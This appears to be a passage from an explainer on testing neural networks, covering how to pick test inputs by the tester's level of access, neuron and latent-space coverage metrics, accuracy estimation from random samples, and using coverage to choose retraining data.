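| What the tester has | Where to start | What might be worth adding |
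|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | A varied set, chosen by geometric diversity or latent-space coverage | Extra inputs from conditions the set leaves out |
| Output labels | The same varied set, then a search for small changes that alter the label | Other networks for the task, to look for disagreements |
| Output confidences | The least confident inputs, with a check for variety | A few confident answers, to look for confident errors |
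| Activations and training data | Still the least confident inputs, if the network gives confidences | Inputs far from the training data, especially if attacks are likely |
| Weights and gradients | All of the above | Gradient-based attacks, and grouping failures by the neurons behind them |

The case for using activations is strongest for a network that doesn't output confidence scores, such as one that steers a car. Neuron coverage is worth trying there because it takes little computation. If the developer shares only the last layer's activations, the tester can still measure how far an input lies from the training data, using the less computationally demanding criteria that Vekariya and colleagues studied.

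A tester who is unsure whether internal signals help can run a small trial. She might use 80 of her first 100 labels on low-confidence inputs and 20 on inputs that an internal score ranks highly. If those 20 reveal faults that the next 20 low-confidence inputs do not, she can use a larger share of her later labels on inputs chosen by the internal score.

To also estimate the network's accuracy, she needs to label a separate random sample. In Zhang and colleagues' classification settings, estimates from random samples were off by about 2 percentage points on average, while estimates from the most surprising inputs were off by 73.

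### Uses that do not depend on finding faults

Coverage can also show what a test set leaves out. If the images have labels, a tester can find a missing class by counting, but labels such as "7" or "stop sign" do not record slant, lighting or distance. Latent-space coverage is better suited to finding gaps than neuron coverage, as Byun and Rayadurgam found with missing digits. Some empty cells in the latent space correspond to images that will never occur in practice, so a person has to decide which gaps matter.

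Neuron coverage can show which parts of a network the tests have barely activated. Ordinary code coverage cannot, because a few inputs can run all of a network's code. Pei and colleagues reached 100% code coverage with ten inputs that activated less than 34% of the neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes DNNCov, a tool that draws the network, marks the neurons that no test has covered and reports how many tests produced the coverage. A developer could use the picture to check whether a new batch of tests repeats an old one, or to find neurons that never respond.

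Coverage may also help choose training data. In Zhang and colleagues' classification settings, retraining on inputs chosen by k-multisection coverage improved accuracy by 4.37 percentage points on average, the largest gain of any method. Geometric diversity improved it by 4.31 points and took about two minutes per dataset, compared with an hour for k-multisection coverage.
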